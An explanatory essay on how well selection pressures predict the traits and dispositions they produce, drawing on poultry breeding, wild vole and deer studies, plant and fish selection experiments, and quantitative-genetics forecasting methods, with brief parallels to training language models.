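# How well selection pressures predict the dispositions they produce, in evolution and in AI training

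## Selection pressures, dispositions and what counts as a prediction

For about twenty years, the breeders of the Dekalb, a commercial line of laying hens, chose each generation's parents by how well they laid when caged alone. The modern hens do lay more when housed alone than an unselected line descended from the Dekalb stock of twenty years earlier. But *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (Muir, Cheng and Croney, 2014) reports that when researchers put the modern hens twelve to a cage with their beaks untrimmed, 89% were dead by 58 weeks of age.

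The breeders knew exactly what they were selecting for. How much could they have predicted from that about the hens they would get? Evolutionary biologists face the same question with wild animals and microbes. So do AI developers, who choose a training procedure and want to know before running it what the resulting system will tend to do.

### Selection and dispositions

A trait is any measurable feature of an individual, such as the depth of a finch's beak, the number of eggs a hen lays in a year or how often she pecks her neighbors. Individuals differ in their traits, and offspring usually inherit part of these differences from their parents. Natural selection occurs when heritable differences affect how many descendants individuals leave, so that the traits associated with more descendants become more common over the generations. A variant's fitness is its expected contribution to later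 generations, and a selection pressure is whatever gives some heritable variants more fitness than others, such as a drought that leaves mostly large seeds on an island or a breeder's rule for choosing which hens reproduce. A selection pressure has no effect without heritable differences. If all the hens in a flock were genetically identical, breeding from the best layers would not increase laying in later generations, because those hens would have laid more only by luck.

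The pressure also depends on whether the breeder applies the rule to single hens or to whole families. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) reported on a program, begun in 1982, that housed all the daughters of one father together and kept or rejected the whole family. An aggressive hen in a single cage did not harm her line under the Dekalb rule, but in Muir's family cages she lowered the family's score and therefore her own chance of leaving descendants.

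People usually want to forecast a disposition, a stable tendency to act in certain ways across situations, including situations that never came up during selection. Observed behavior is evidence about a disposition, but several dispositions can produce the same behavior. In digital evolution, for example, programmers copy digital "genomes", alter the copies at random and keep the ones that score best on a formula they have written, the fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from people who do this. In one, three researchers wanted to evolve small neural networks that would learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The high-scoring networks that evolved ignored the objects almost completely. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could score perfectly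 by reversing whatever had happened last. The alternation was a proxy, something that accompanied success during selection and that the networks responded to instead of the difference between food and poison. The strategy stopped working when the researchers shuffled the order.

AI training has its own version of selection pressure. A neural network, such as a language model, is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose a body of data, such as text from the internet, and a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the model does on its task, such as predicting the next word. Gradient descent calculates a small change to every parameter that would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, the model acts in an environment, such as a game or a set of programming problems, and receives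 a reward. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the actions that led to high reward more likely. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts one set of parameters instead of selecting among a population that reproduces. The counterpart of a selection pressure is whatever in the loss, the data and the environment causes some behaviors to be reinforced over others.

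### Five claims about one flock

"Predicting the result of selection" can mean at least five different claims, and someone can be right about one and badly wrong about another. The hens illustrate all of them.

The easiest prediction is the direction in which the selected trait will move. Breeders who selected hens for egg production predicted that it would rise, and it did when the hens were kept in single cages.

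Predicting the size of a change is harder than predicting its direction, and more useful. In Muir's family-selected line, yearly mortality in group cages fell from 68% to 8.8% over about five generations, while the number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. A forecast of "fewer deaths" would have been correct but too vague for a farmer to plan around. The breeder's equation, the standard formula for the response to selection, is used to predict the size. Even after the change has happened, its size depends on which deaths are counted. By 58 weeks in the twelve-bird cages, 54% of the unselected hens had died against 89% of the modern Dekalb hens, a rise of about two thirds. Durham (2009), in *Breeding Gentler Laying Hens that Still Produce Eggs to Industry Standard*, an article from the US Department of Agriculture, reports that deaths from aggression and cannibalism rose about tenfold.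 If both figures describe the same birds, pecking killed fewer than one in ten of the unselected hens, and most of their deaths had some other cause.

Selection can also change traits that nobody selected for, which geneticists call correlated responses. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists the rise in aggression among the unexpected results of selecting for production. The wider literature would not have shown in advance whether aggression would rise or fall. According to *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production*, selection for egg output has made hens more dominant and aggressive, but selection for juvenile body weight reduced aggressive encounters, and hens that convert feed efficiently were less aggressive than inefficient ones. These findings need not conflict, since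 "production" may be too coarse a description of what the breeders selected for.

A forecaster might also make a claim about the inner mechanism or motive that makes a hen of this line peck. Dominance and fear are both candidates. An older hypothesis is that feather pecking is misdirected foraging, though Fu and colleagues cite recent work in which pecking and foraging did not correlate. Brain chemistry may also be involved. Durham mentions preliminary signs of lower dopamine in the gentler birds, while Fu and colleagues point to serotonin. In their pilot study, chicks given gut bacteria from non-aggressive hens pecked less aggressively than chicks given bacteria from aggressive ones. The egg records can't be used to choose among these explanations, because all of them are compatible with a hen that lays well alone.

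The Dekalb forecast failed on the remaining claim, which was about behavior in a new environment. In single cages the modern line laid best, the family-selected line came next and the unselected line last. In twelve-bird cages the family-selected line beat both of the others, and only 20% of its hens had died by 58 weeks. It also survived heat better, although heat had played no part in its selection. The 89% figure needs a caveat because the experimenters kept the lights fully on and left the beaks whole to avoid suppressing the pecking, whereas commercial farms dim the lights and trim the beaks. Still, the tendency to peck had presumably been building up for years in birds housed alone, where a breeder could not have seen it.

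Knowing the mechanism would help predict behavior in new environments. For example, if hens peck out of fear of other birds, group size should matter a great deal, but if they are foraging, giving them something to scratch in might solve the problem. Prediction doesn't always require knowing the mechanism, though. Ortiz-Barrientos, James and colleagues argue in *Predictive Evolutionary Genomics* that evolutionary outcomes can be more predictable than the mechanisms behind them, because many small accidents average out at a higher level.

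The same five claims apply to a trained model. A developer may predict that a test score will rise, and by how much, without knowing what else will change, what the model is in effect pursuing, or how it will behave outside training conditions.

### Predicting and explaining afterwards

Explaining the dead hens now is different from having predicted them. In *Prediction in ecology and evolution*, Hendry (2023) treats a claim as a prediction if it is made before the forecaster knows the outcome, even if that outcome lies in the present or the past. For example, the biologist Richard Alexander argued that under the right conditions evolution ought to produce a eusocial vertebrate, one that lives as ants do, with workers that do not breed. Naked mole-rats already lived that way, but nobody knew it yet, so his claim counts as a prediction.

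An account fitted to a known result is a retrodiction, or in Hendry's term a postdiction. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained in 1979 that evolutionary biology was full of these accounts, which are still called "just-so stories". Hendry has little objection to them as a source of ideas. A just-so story can generate a prediction for the next study to test, but the study that inspired the story doesn't count as evidence for it.

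The standard for what counts as a prediction should be strict because hindsight makes results look obvious. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks. He wanted them to walk, and scored each by its average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds. The creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, which covered ground quickly for a short time. Once one has heard this, it seems inevitable. But a later episode, which Lehman and colleagues also recount, suggests that such an explanation may be of little help in predicting what evolves next. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted creatures that jump, and scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Some evolved into motionless towers. Krcah understood the loophole and closed it by scoring instead how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. He was surprised when the next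 creatures evolved a heavy head on a long thin pole and kicked the foot of the pole into the air as they toppled.

The hens fall somewhere in between. The geneticist Bruce Griffing had worked out a theory of selection among animals that affect one another. A hen's genes influence both her own laying and how her cagemates fare. Griffing showed that if these two effects correlate negatively, so that genes good for the bird are bad for her neighbors, then selecting the best individuals produces hens that are worse for their cagemates. This was a real prediction, but a conditional one. Applying it to the Dekalb line would have required an estimate of that correlation for those birds.

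Researchers who have only old data can still test a model's predictions by fitting the model to part of the data and checking how well it predicts the rest. Biologists call this method cross-validation, or hindcasting when the withheld part lies in the past. It works as long as nobody looks at the withheld data while adjusting the model.

### Stating a forecast and scoring it

A forecast has to be specific enough that it could turn out wrong. *Towards evolutionary predictions*, a review by Wortel, Agashe and colleagues of how different fields forecast evolution, describes forecasts by their scope (what they are about), horizon (how far ahead they extend), precision (how detailed they are) and predictive risk (how unlikely the claimed result seemed beforehand). Predicting that certain bacteria will become resistant to an antibiotic carries little predictive risk. In an HIV example cited in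 the review, the virus became resistant within three months through the same mutation in 19 of 20 patients who took only the drug 3TC. A doctor who had predicted that mutation within three months for each patient would have made a precise forecast, with some predictive risk, and been right 95% of the time.

Evolutionary forecasts are usually useful only over short periods. Wortel and colleagues estimate that forecasts of influenza strain frequencies are useful for about a year. Ortiz-Barrientos and colleagues estimate that forecasts from measured traits and their genetic correlations hold for roughly 5 to 20 generations, after which the correlations have changed too much. They estimate 20 to 100 generations for forecasts that track individual genes, and more than 100 for forecasts based on scores that combine many small genetic effects.

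The crudest way to score a set of forecasts is the share of correct directions. Correctly forecasting the direction of change for seven out of ten traits is weak evidence of skill, because coin flips would do at least as well about 17% of the time. If the forecasts are numbers, they can be scored by the correlation, r, between forecast and result, which runs from −1 to 1. But r doesn't detect constant errors of scale, so a forecaster whose every number is exactly double the result still gets a perfect 1. Squaring r gives r², the share of the variation in the results that the forecasts account for after correcting for any such error.

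All of these numbers need a baseline, some lazy rule that anyone could have used, such as "no change" or "same as last year". One common way to make the comparison is

skill = 1 − (squared error of the forecasts ÷ squared error of the baseline)

so that 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the lazy rule and a negative value is worse. Ortiz-Barrientos and colleagues report that forecasters can name the dominant influenza lineage a year ahead with about 93% accuracy. That is impressive if the dominant lineage changes most years, and much less so if last year's winner usually wins again.

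These formulas don't apply to claims about inner mechanisms. To score such a claim, a researcher has to find a situation where rival mechanisms would produce different behavior, as shuffling the food and the poison did, and commit to a prediction before seeing the result.

### Chance and missing data

*Increasing our ability to predict contemporary evolution*, a 2020 comment in *Nature Communications* by Nosil, Flaxman and colleagues, distinguishes forecasts that fail because the result was unknowable from those that fail because the forecaster knew too little. Mutations arise at random, gene frequencies in small populations drift by chance, and no amount of study can remove this randomness. Selection itself is not random, and forecasts of it often fail because nobody has measured the environment, the selection or the genetics well enough. Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the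 start grow into large ones, only look random. More data would in principle make them predictable, though in practice the data may be impossible to get.

The predictability of evolution can differ greatly between species. In two well-studied animals, researchers used past values in a long series to forecast later ones and computed r². It was about 0.14 for the beak size of a Galápagos finch and about 0.90 for the balance of striped and unstriped forms in a Californian stick insect. Biologists understand selection on the finches well. Drought changes the mix of large and small seeds, which favors one beak or another, but biologists cannot forecast the rain. In the stick insects, selection regulates itself because birds seem to concentrate on whichever form is common, so the rare form does better until it is no longer rare. Biologists do not fully understand this process, though. In an experiment,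 the striped form increased strongly when it started at 20% of the population, but when it started at 80% the changes followed no clear pattern.

Understanding the selection pressure well did not guarantee a good forecast for the finches, though a partial understanding was enough for the stick insects. With the Dekalb hens, the problem seems to have been missing data rather than bad luck. Breeders could have foreseen it if they had known Griffing's correlation or had observed a few dozen hens in a shared cage.

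## How far a selected trait moves

To forecast how much a trait will change in one generation, breeders multiply two numbers. The selection differential, S, is the gap between the average of the animals they choose as parents and the average of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that is due to additive genetic differences, meaning gene effects that simply add up and so pass from parent to offspring in a regular way. The breeder's equation is

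R = h²S

where R, the response, is how far the offspring's average lies from the old population average.

Suppose a flock averages 100 points on a trait, the breeder picks parents that average 110, and the heritability is 0.3. The parents' advantage (S) is 10 points, so the expected gain (R) is 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, and the offspring should average 103. The offspring don't inherit the other 7 points because those came from good food, luck or gene combinations that reproduction breaks up.

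*A method to predict the response to directional selection* (Milocco and Salazar-Ciudad, 2022) lists three conditions for this prediction to work. The offspring's trait must vary linearly with the parents' trait, which is roughly true if many genes each have a small effect. Good and bad environments must be distributed randomly across families. The measured trait must not share genes with an unmeasured trait also under selection.

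Even then, the equation is only guaranteed for a single generation, because selection, mutation and chance all change the genetic variation that the next response depends on. Over ten generations of selection with the same S, the flock's average would reach 130 if heritability stayed at 0.3, but only about 125 if heritability fell steadily from 0.3 to 0.2.

### When a breeder does the selecting

Once the offspring have been measured, a breeder can divide the response by the selection differential to get the realized heritability. If the flock's offspring had averaged 102 instead of 103, the realized heritability would be 0.2. Comparing this value with the heritability estimated beforehand from the resemblance between relatives directly tests the theory.

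Sheridan (1988) collected the animal experiments that had both estimated and realized heritability and found no strong agreement between the two. James (1990) replied that much of the disagreement looked like sampling error. Thompson and Atkins recount the exchange in *Sources of information for estimating heritability from selection experiments* (1994) and add that the two figures need not agree even in theory. Selection creates associations between genes that hide some of the variation, and inbreeding in a small flock removes more, so realized heritability should tend to be lower.

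From 1956 to 1974, researchers kept three flocks of Scottish Blackface sheep, each with about 270 ewes and 10 rams a year. They bred one flock from lambs whose cannon bones (a bone of the lower leg) were long for their body weight, another from lambs whose cannon bones were short for their weight, and the third from parents picked at random. After four years, the realized heritability (the response per unit of selection) was 0.37 upward and 0.64 downward, each with a standard error of about 0.13. After nineteen years the figures were 0.54 and 0.57, so most of the early asymmetry had been sampling error. Comparing relatives within the unselected flock gave a heritability of 0.70, while the divergence between the two selected flocks gave 0.57, a gap that sampling error explains less easily. A forecast based on the unselected sheep would have overestimated the response by roughly a fifth.

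That is still a good forecast, and it held up for two decades. In other selection experiments, a trait can respond more in one direction than the other, for example if most of the genes that increase it are already common, which leaves more room to go down than up, or if very small animals breed poorly. A population under constant selection also eventually uses up the useful variation and stops responding unless mutation supplies more. It can stop sooner if the most extreme animals are the least fertile, because natural selection then counteracts the breeder's selection. The breeder's equation with a fixed h² leaves out these limits, so it predicts that the trait will keep rising forever.

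### Missing responses in the wild

Nobody chooses the parents in a wild population, so biologists estimate S by following individuals through their lives to see which ones leave offspring. They have done this for many populations, and they usually find that a trait's average stays the same even though the trait is heritable and selection favors more of it. Biologists call this evolutionary stasis, and the body size of Soay sheep and red deer is a standard example. Juha Merilä, Ben Sheldon and Loeske Kruuk reviewed the problem in 2001. Pujol, Blanchet and colleagues examined it again in *The Missing Response to Selection in the Wild* (2018), using surveys that had run for 10 to 70 years, and a missing response still appeared to be the norm.

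Across 151 estimates, the heritability of body mass averages 0.33, and selection almost always favors larger animals. The equation therefore predicts that species should quickly evolve larger bodies. Over geological time they do tend to get larger, but orders of magnitude more slowly than predicted.

Some traits that appear not to have responded to selection may have changed about as much as predicted. Finding no significant change does not necessarily show that the change differs from the forecast, especially when both estimates are imprecise. Pujol and colleagues think the genetic estimates are often so imprecise that researchers should make only qualitative forecasts. They also discuss eight biological mechanisms that can speed up or slow down a response. When they overlay the expected effects of all eight, the most likely outcome is a weaker response than the equation predicts, but I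 don't put much weight on this exercise.

The overlay gives every mechanism the same weight, and Pujol and colleagues point out that the mechanisms may look common in the literature because researchers looked for explanations of stasis. In Hendry's terms, the overlay is a postdiction. Detailed studies of single populations are more informative because researchers can see which cause is at work.

### Environmental links between trait and fitness

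*Bigger Is Fitter?* (Bonnet, Wandeler and colleagues, 2017) reports on an isolated population of snow voles studied from 2006 to 2014 on a rocky slope in the Swiss Alps. The researchers caught 937 voles 3,382 times and worked out the family tree from DNA. Heavier voles survived better and had more offspring, with a selection differential of 0.86 g on an average adult mass of about 42 g. The heritability of mass was 0.21 and a generation lasted 1.2 years. From these estimates, the breeder's equation predicts a gain of about 0.17 g a year. The voles' average mass rose by at most 0.08 g a year, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

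The population was evolving, although this looks like one more case of stasis. The breeder's equation assumes that an extra gram benefits a vole equally whether it comes from genes or food. Suppose instead that some voles have plenty of food, which makes them heavy and also lets them raise many young. Their young inherit no genes for being heavy. This matters less in a breeder's barn, because the breeder picks the heavy animals to reproduce, so their weight causes their success.

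The Robertson-Price identity avoids the problem by ignoring the animals' actual weights. Call the part of a vole's mass that is due to its additive genes its breeding value, a, and call its number of offspring divided by the population average its relative fitness, w. Each vole contributes to the next generation in proportion to w, so the average breeding value changes by

R = mean(w × a) − mean(a) = cov(w, a)

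where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities go up and down together. Take four voles, two with genes for being 1 g lighter than average and two with genes for being 1 g heavier. If the light pair leave 1.2 times the average number of offspring and the heavy pair 0.8 times, the next generation's genes will be for voles 0.2 g lighter. It makes no difference which of the four happened to be fat.

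Nobody can observe breeding values directly, so researchers estimate the covariance from the pedigree, in effect by checking whether the relatives of heavy voles leave more offspring. In the snow voles, they left fewer. The estimated genetic change was −0.29 g a year (95% interval −0.55 to −0.07), so the forecast had the wrong sign. If the total association between mass and fitness was +0.86 g per generation and the genetic part was about −0.35 g, the environmental part must have been around +1.2 g. A second method, which tracks estimated breeding values over the years, gave a much smaller decline of 0.07 g a year, so the direction of the change is better established than its size.

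Bonnet and colleagues traced the decline to young voles dying in their first winter. They propose that a vole with genes for a small adult body finishes growing sooner, which helps if the snow comes early. The snow-free season was shorter from 2008 onward, and in those years selection favored a small predicted adult mass. With this selection, the breeder's equation predicted a loss of between 0.24 and 0.72 g a year, which fits the −0.29. But they arrived at this explanation after seeing the result and call it partly speculative, so it still needs a test on new data.

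The identity gives the rate of genetic change but not its cause. If genes for low mass also made voles resistant to some parasite, selection for resistance would produce the same covariance. The identity also requires measurable genetic variation in fitness, which is often hard to find. *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird* (Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis, 2022) used 28 years of records on about 6,000 common terns, and its estimates of this variation were still close to zero with wide uncertainty. *Very low levels of direct additive genetic variance in fitness* (McFarlane, Gorrell and colleagues, 2014) reports very little in red squirrels. And a researcher can only calculate the covariance once the animals have finished breeding, so it doesn't show how selection will act in a later year.

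### Masking by a changing environment

If the voles' genes were changing toward lower mass while their average mass held steady or rose slightly, something else must have been making them heavier. Bonnet and colleagues do not know what it was. The population had shrunk, so there may have been more food for each vole. Measurements of body mass alone would not have revealed the genetic change.

The environment can also make a response to selection look larger than it is. On the Scottish island of Rum, red deer now give birth earlier in the year than they used to. Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues (2019), in *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date*, analyzed 3,384 births to 740 females between 1972 and 2016. Females that calved earlier had more offspring over their lives, and birth date had a heritability of 0.17. The table compares the predicted change with the observed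 change.

| Change in birth date, 1972–2016 | Days | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Breeder's equation forecast | −1.45 | −3.01 to −0.60 |
| Estimated genetic change | −2.1 | −4.5 to 0.7 |
| Observed change | −12.3 | −14.5 to −10.1 |

Biologists sometimes cite the deer as a success for the breeder's equation, which is reasonable if they mean only the genetic part of the change. The equation's forecast of the total shift in calving dates was wrong by a factor of eight. Warmer autumns account for perhaps 1.4 days of the difference, and changes in the females' ages and breeding histories account for about 0.9. Roughly 5 days remain unexplained.

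Even the genetic match is uncertain, because the interval for the estimated change includes zero and 9% of simulations with no selection produced a shift at least as large. The Robertson-Price identity gave a larger genetic change, −4.9 days, with an interval from −10.6 to −0.7. All the methods estimate a change in the same direction, so selection probably played a part, but the intervals are so wide that quite different forecasts would also have matched. There was an earlier apparent success with the birth dates of North American red squirrels. According to *Climate change and mammals*, the equation predicted an advance of 0.6 days per generation and the estimated genetic change was 0.8, but other biologists later criticized the method used to estimate the genetic change.

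### Unmeasured traits and fluctuating selection

Selection on an unmeasured trait can also bias a forecast, because selection on one trait moves other traits that the same genes affect. Accounting for more traits hardly changed either forecast here, although this bias is a popular explanation for stasis. Adding body length and tail length left the vole forecast with the wrong sign, and adding calf weight moved the deer forecast from −1.45 to −1.41 days. These checks cover only the traits that researchers measured.

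Selection also changes from year to year and differs between groups of animals, and a single value of S for the whole period averages over these differences. Among the voles, a large predicted adult mass made no difference to survival in 2006 and 2007 but reduced it afterward. Among the deer, the equation predicts an advance of about 2 days if it uses only females that died naturally, and essentially no change if it uses only those shot by hunters after wandering out of the study area.

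The clearest measurements of year-to-year changes come from partridge pea, an annual legume. In *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field*, Shaw, Geyer and colleagues (2026) studied three populations in Minnesota and Iowa. They forecast fitness, measured as the number of seeds produced per seed planted. For this trait, the expected gain under the breeder's equation is the additive genetic variance in fitness divided by average fitness. To separate genetic change from the effects of weather, they planted seeds from the same families in three successive years, alongside the offspring of earlier plants.

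The plants adapted in the predicted direction, and in all but one case the genetic gain was clearly above zero. The gain was generally well below the prediction, however, and differences between years usually mattered far more. At Grey Cloud Dunes in Minnesota, selection in 2015 raised average fitness from 2.02 to 2.19 seeds per seed planted. The same families produced only 0.92 in 2016 and 4.41 in 2017, so a good weather forecast would have predicted seed numbers better than a perfect estimate of the genetic variance. Many families that did well one year did badly the next, so selection in one year was a poor guide to what would succeed the following year.

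### How much of the error is chance?

If forecasts fail because of chance, better measurements will not help. For a single generation, it is easy to compare chance with ignorance. Gompert, Flaxman and colleagues, in *Laplace’s demon in biology*, show that the variance of the forecast error is the sum of two terms:

V_A ÷ (2Nₑ) + (h²)² × var(S)

The first term comes from genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a finite population. V_A is the additive genetic variance and Nₑ is the effective population size, which is usually well below the number of animals alive. The second term comes from not knowing S exactly.

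If the trait in the earlier flock, with its heritability of 0.3, has a standard deviation of 15, then V_A is 67.5. With an effective size of 100, drift adds an error of about 0.6 points to the forecast of 103. If the breeder knows S only as 10 give or take 2, that adds another 0.6. Being unsure whether the heritability is 0.2 or 0.4 would add 1 point in either direction. The breeder can reduce the last two errors by measuring more, but not the error from drift.

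Gompert and colleagues used simulations to compare how drift and uncertainty about selection affect evolution over many generations. They based one set on Californian stick insects, whose striped form does better when it is rare, and ran 100 simulations under each condition. When they specified selection exactly and let only drift vary, the frequency of the striped form typically differed between runs by about 6 percentage points. When they removed drift and made selection as uncertain as it was after a real field experiment with 500 insects per treatment, the difference was about 9 points. Doubling the size of the experiment reduced this to about 6.5 points, and increasing it fivefold reduced it little further.

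In a second set, modeled on the Galápagos finches, ignorance mattered even more. Uncertainty about rainfall, selection or the genes involved, alone or together, made the spread in beak size four to ten times as wide as drift did. Tripling the number of experiments on how seeds affect selection removed most of the uncertainty from that source, though the gain was less clear when the genes were uncertain too.

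These figures measure how much the simulated runs differ from one another, not how far they are from real insects or finches. Gompert and colleagues also assumed throughout that they had the right general form of selection, which real forecasters may not have. In 2018 Patrik Nosil and others tried to forecast the stick insects' body color as well as their stripes. According to Milocco and Salazar-Ciudad's summary, the method that worked for the stripes failed for color, where selection was more complicated and nobody knew its form. Both traits belonged to the same population in the same years, so it is hard to blame the failure on drift alone.

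### Correcting forecasts with past errors

A forecaster who cannot find the cause of an error can still learn from it. If the breeder's equation has predicted a gain of 3 for several generations and the population has gained about 2 each time, the sensible forecast for the next generation is 2. Milocco and Salazar-Ciudad turned this idea into a method by adding a bias term to the equation:

forecast change = h²S + b

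where b is the running estimate of how far off the equation has been. (They apply the version for several traits at once, which also uses the genetic correlations between them.)

The error in any one generation is mostly noise, so the method separates out the steady part with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that engineers use to navigate aircraft. Each generation, the filter compares the new measurements with its prediction and moves its estimate of b by some fraction of the difference. The fraction is larger when the measurements are more reliable. The method sets it by trying different noise settings on recent generations, typically the last 5 or 15, and keeping whichever would have forecast them best.

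The researchers tested the filter on fruit flies and on 32 computer simulations of evolving teeth, each 30 generations long. They bred three lines of flies toward a particular wing shape for 20 generations, measuring 200 flies per line in each generation and keeping the half that came closest. On average, the filter predicted more accurately than the breeder's equation in both tests. It helped most when the genetic estimates were out of date or when the researchers deliberately left out traits that were under selection. When they gave the equation fresh genetic estimates every generation and error-free measurements of selection, the filter's typical error was no lower than the equation's.

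In the flies, the filter with a rough genetic estimate from a few generations did better than the breeder's equation with an estimate from many. This is useful in practice because recording averages takes much less work than tracking the relatives of thousands of flies. The filtering itself also mattered, since simply subtracting the average of the equation's recent errors gave forecasts more than 23% worse. The main scores for the flies compare each forecast with a smooth curve fitted to all 20 generations, which may favor a method that smooths. However, the filter's accumulated errors also stayed closer to zero when measured against the raw data.

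The method forecasts one generation at a time and only works while the direction of selection stays the same. A breeder who starts a new line or changes the selection rule has no past errors to correct with, so must rely on the breeder's equation alone for the first few generations.

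## Which other traits change with it

Breeding for one trait usually changes others, much as fine-tuning a language model on one task can change its behavior on others. One reason is pleiotropy, where a single gene affects several traits. For example, a gene that speeds up growth may also make an animal mature earlier. The other reason is linkage, where genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so selecting for one makes its neighbor more common too. Reproduction separates linked genes over many generations, but it can't separate the effects of a single pleiotropic gene.

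### Lande's equation

In 1979 Russell Lande extended the breeder's equation to several traits at once:

Δz = Gβ

Δz is the list of changes in the trait averages over one generation. The G matrix is a table with each trait's additive genetic variance on the diagonal and the additive genetic covariance of each pair of traits in the other cells. A covariance is negative if the genes that raise one trait tend to lower the other.

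β is the list of selection gradients. A trait's gradient measures the direct selection on it, meaning how much relative fitness rises when that trait goes up by one unit and the other traits in the list stay the same. The selection differential S doesn't separate this out, because the chosen parents may be above average in a trait only because it tends to accompany the one that mattered.

Suppose two traits each have a genetic variance of 4, their covariance is −2, and selection favors an increase in both, with β = (0.5, 0.2). Then

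Δz₁ = 4 × 0.5 + (−2) × 0.2 = 2 − 0.4 = 1.6

Δz₂ = (−2) × 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = −1 + 0.8 = −0.2

The second trait falls although selection favors it, because the strong selection on the first trait lowers it by more than direct selection raises it. The second trait would rise by 0.8 if the covariance were zero and by 1.8 if it were +2. It falls only when the covariance is below −1.6, so a forecaster whose estimate of the covariance is −2, give or take 0.5, can't be sure whether the trait will rise or fall.

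### Predicted and observed changes

In *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, Zu, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) applied the equation to 16 traits of field mustard: height, three measures of flower size and the amounts of 12 scent compounds. They estimated G from unselected plants and β from the selection that had occurred. This tests whether G correctly converts selection into change, an easier task than also forecasting the selection.

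In one experiment, researchers bred a tall line from the tallest plants and a short line from the shortest for three generations. Height changed in the predicted direction in both lines, but by less than predicted. All the other traits had a positive genetic covariance with height, so the equation predicted that they would increase in the tall line and decrease in the short one. Most of the scents changed in the predicted direction, but about half of those predictions were too uncertain to rule out no change. Contrary to the prediction, the flowers got bigger in the short line and hardly changed in the tall line.

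In a second experiment, bumblebees or hoverflies pollinated the plants for nine generations. Under bumblebees, height and nine of the 12 scent compounds changed about as much as predicted, and for seven of those compounds the prediction was clearly different from zero. In three of the seven, direct selection acted against the compound but covariances with other traits raised it anyway, the reverse of the worked example. The equation's predictions were much worse under hoverflies. Flower size changed in the opposite direction to its prediction, and only one compound both matched its prediction and had a prediction distinguishable from zero. However, the scent compounds changed little under hoverflies, so there was less change to predict.

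An experiment on medaka, a small Japanese fish, selected on two traits at once, and even the selection gradients (β) were not obvious from the breeders' rule. Le Rouzic, Renneville and colleagues (2020), in *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics*, bred a Large, a Small and a Control line for six generations. They chose parents by their length at about 75 days and discarded any fish that had not matured by then. Size and maturity are correlated, and once the researchers separated the two, the gradient on maturity was positive in the Small line and negative in the Large line, although discarding immature fish would be expected to favor maturity in every line.

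The genetic correlation between length and maturity (their covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1) was 0.87 in the Control line. The equation therefore predicted that the Large fish would become longer and mature earlier, and that the Small fish would become shorter and mature later. The Large fish became about 1 mm, or 6%, longer than the Control fish, with nearly all of the gain in the first two generations, but the Small fish did not become shorter. Realized heritability of length was 0.06 in the Large line and about zero in the Small line, compared with the 0.30 estimated from the Control fish. Contrary to the prediction, the Large fish matured later and the Small fish matured earlier.

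Drift could have produced the small changes in maturity, but simulations showed that it could not account for the gap between prediction and result. Le Rouzic and colleagues also considered 13 textbook explanations for lopsided responses and found none convincing on its own. The experiment had only one line of each kind, so it can't show how often this result would recur. Still, ignoring the covariance and assuming that maturity would follow its own gradient would have predicted the right direction in both lines. The same assumption would often have predicted the wrong direction for the mustard pollinated by bumblebees.

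These mixed results fit Le Rouzic and colleagues' summary of earlier work, in which correlated responses tend to go in the predicted direction but responses to selection on several traits are inconsistent. *Eleven generations of selection for the duration of fertility* reports a much closer match in ducks, where the selected trait rose by 4.36 (predicted 4.00) and one correlated trait rose by 2.79 (predicted 2.60). But the predictions appear to use the same birds' records, so the match is weaker evidence that such responses can be forecast.

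G can also change quickly. In the mustard bred for tallness, the genetic variance in height fell from about 23 cm² to 2.8 cm² within three generations, so the original G would overstate the direct response of height to the same gradient about eightfold. The short line kept nearly all of its variance. When Zu and colleagues applied 10,000 random sets of gradients to the matrices, the responses predicted from the control and short lines had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.73 for the control and tall lines. Forecasts for a trait under strong selection may therefore hold for less time than the estimated 5 to 20 generations.

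### Side effects in farm animals

Farm animals provide a much longer record, though a less controlled one. *Health and Welfare in Genetically High Producing Dairy Cows* (Oltenacu, 2007) reports that in many countries, milk production per cow more than doubled in 40 years, while cows became less fertile, less healthy and shorter-lived. The body mass of broiler chickens, raised for meat, increased by about 300% over 60 years. *Beyond the Chicken* reports that heart disorders and lameness are common in these birds, although some researchers attribute part of the lameness to how the industry raises them.

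The standard review is *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998). *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* summarizes the review as finding that animals from populations selected for high production efficiency seem to be at greater risk of behavioral, physiological and immunological problems. It also cites a later meta-analysis in which selecting poultry for fast growth substantially weakened their immune function.

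Some biologists had foreseen this in general terms. Resource allocation theory, which *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield* traces to work by Goddard and Beilharz in 1977, holds that an animal has limited resources, so a cow that puts more of them into milk has less left for fertility, movement or immune defense. Better feeding can delay this trade-off until resources become limiting again. The theory predicted that some function would decline, but not which one, how badly or when. According to Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch source on agriculture, the fertility problem in dairy cows became apparent around 2000, and breeders then stopped selecting mainly for milk traits.

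Other side effects depended on particular genes, which a theory about limited resources could not have identified. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) describes porcine stress syndrome, a disorder associated with breeding for lean, fast-growing pigs. Researchers have linked it to a recessive single-letter DNA change in a gene involved in calcium release.

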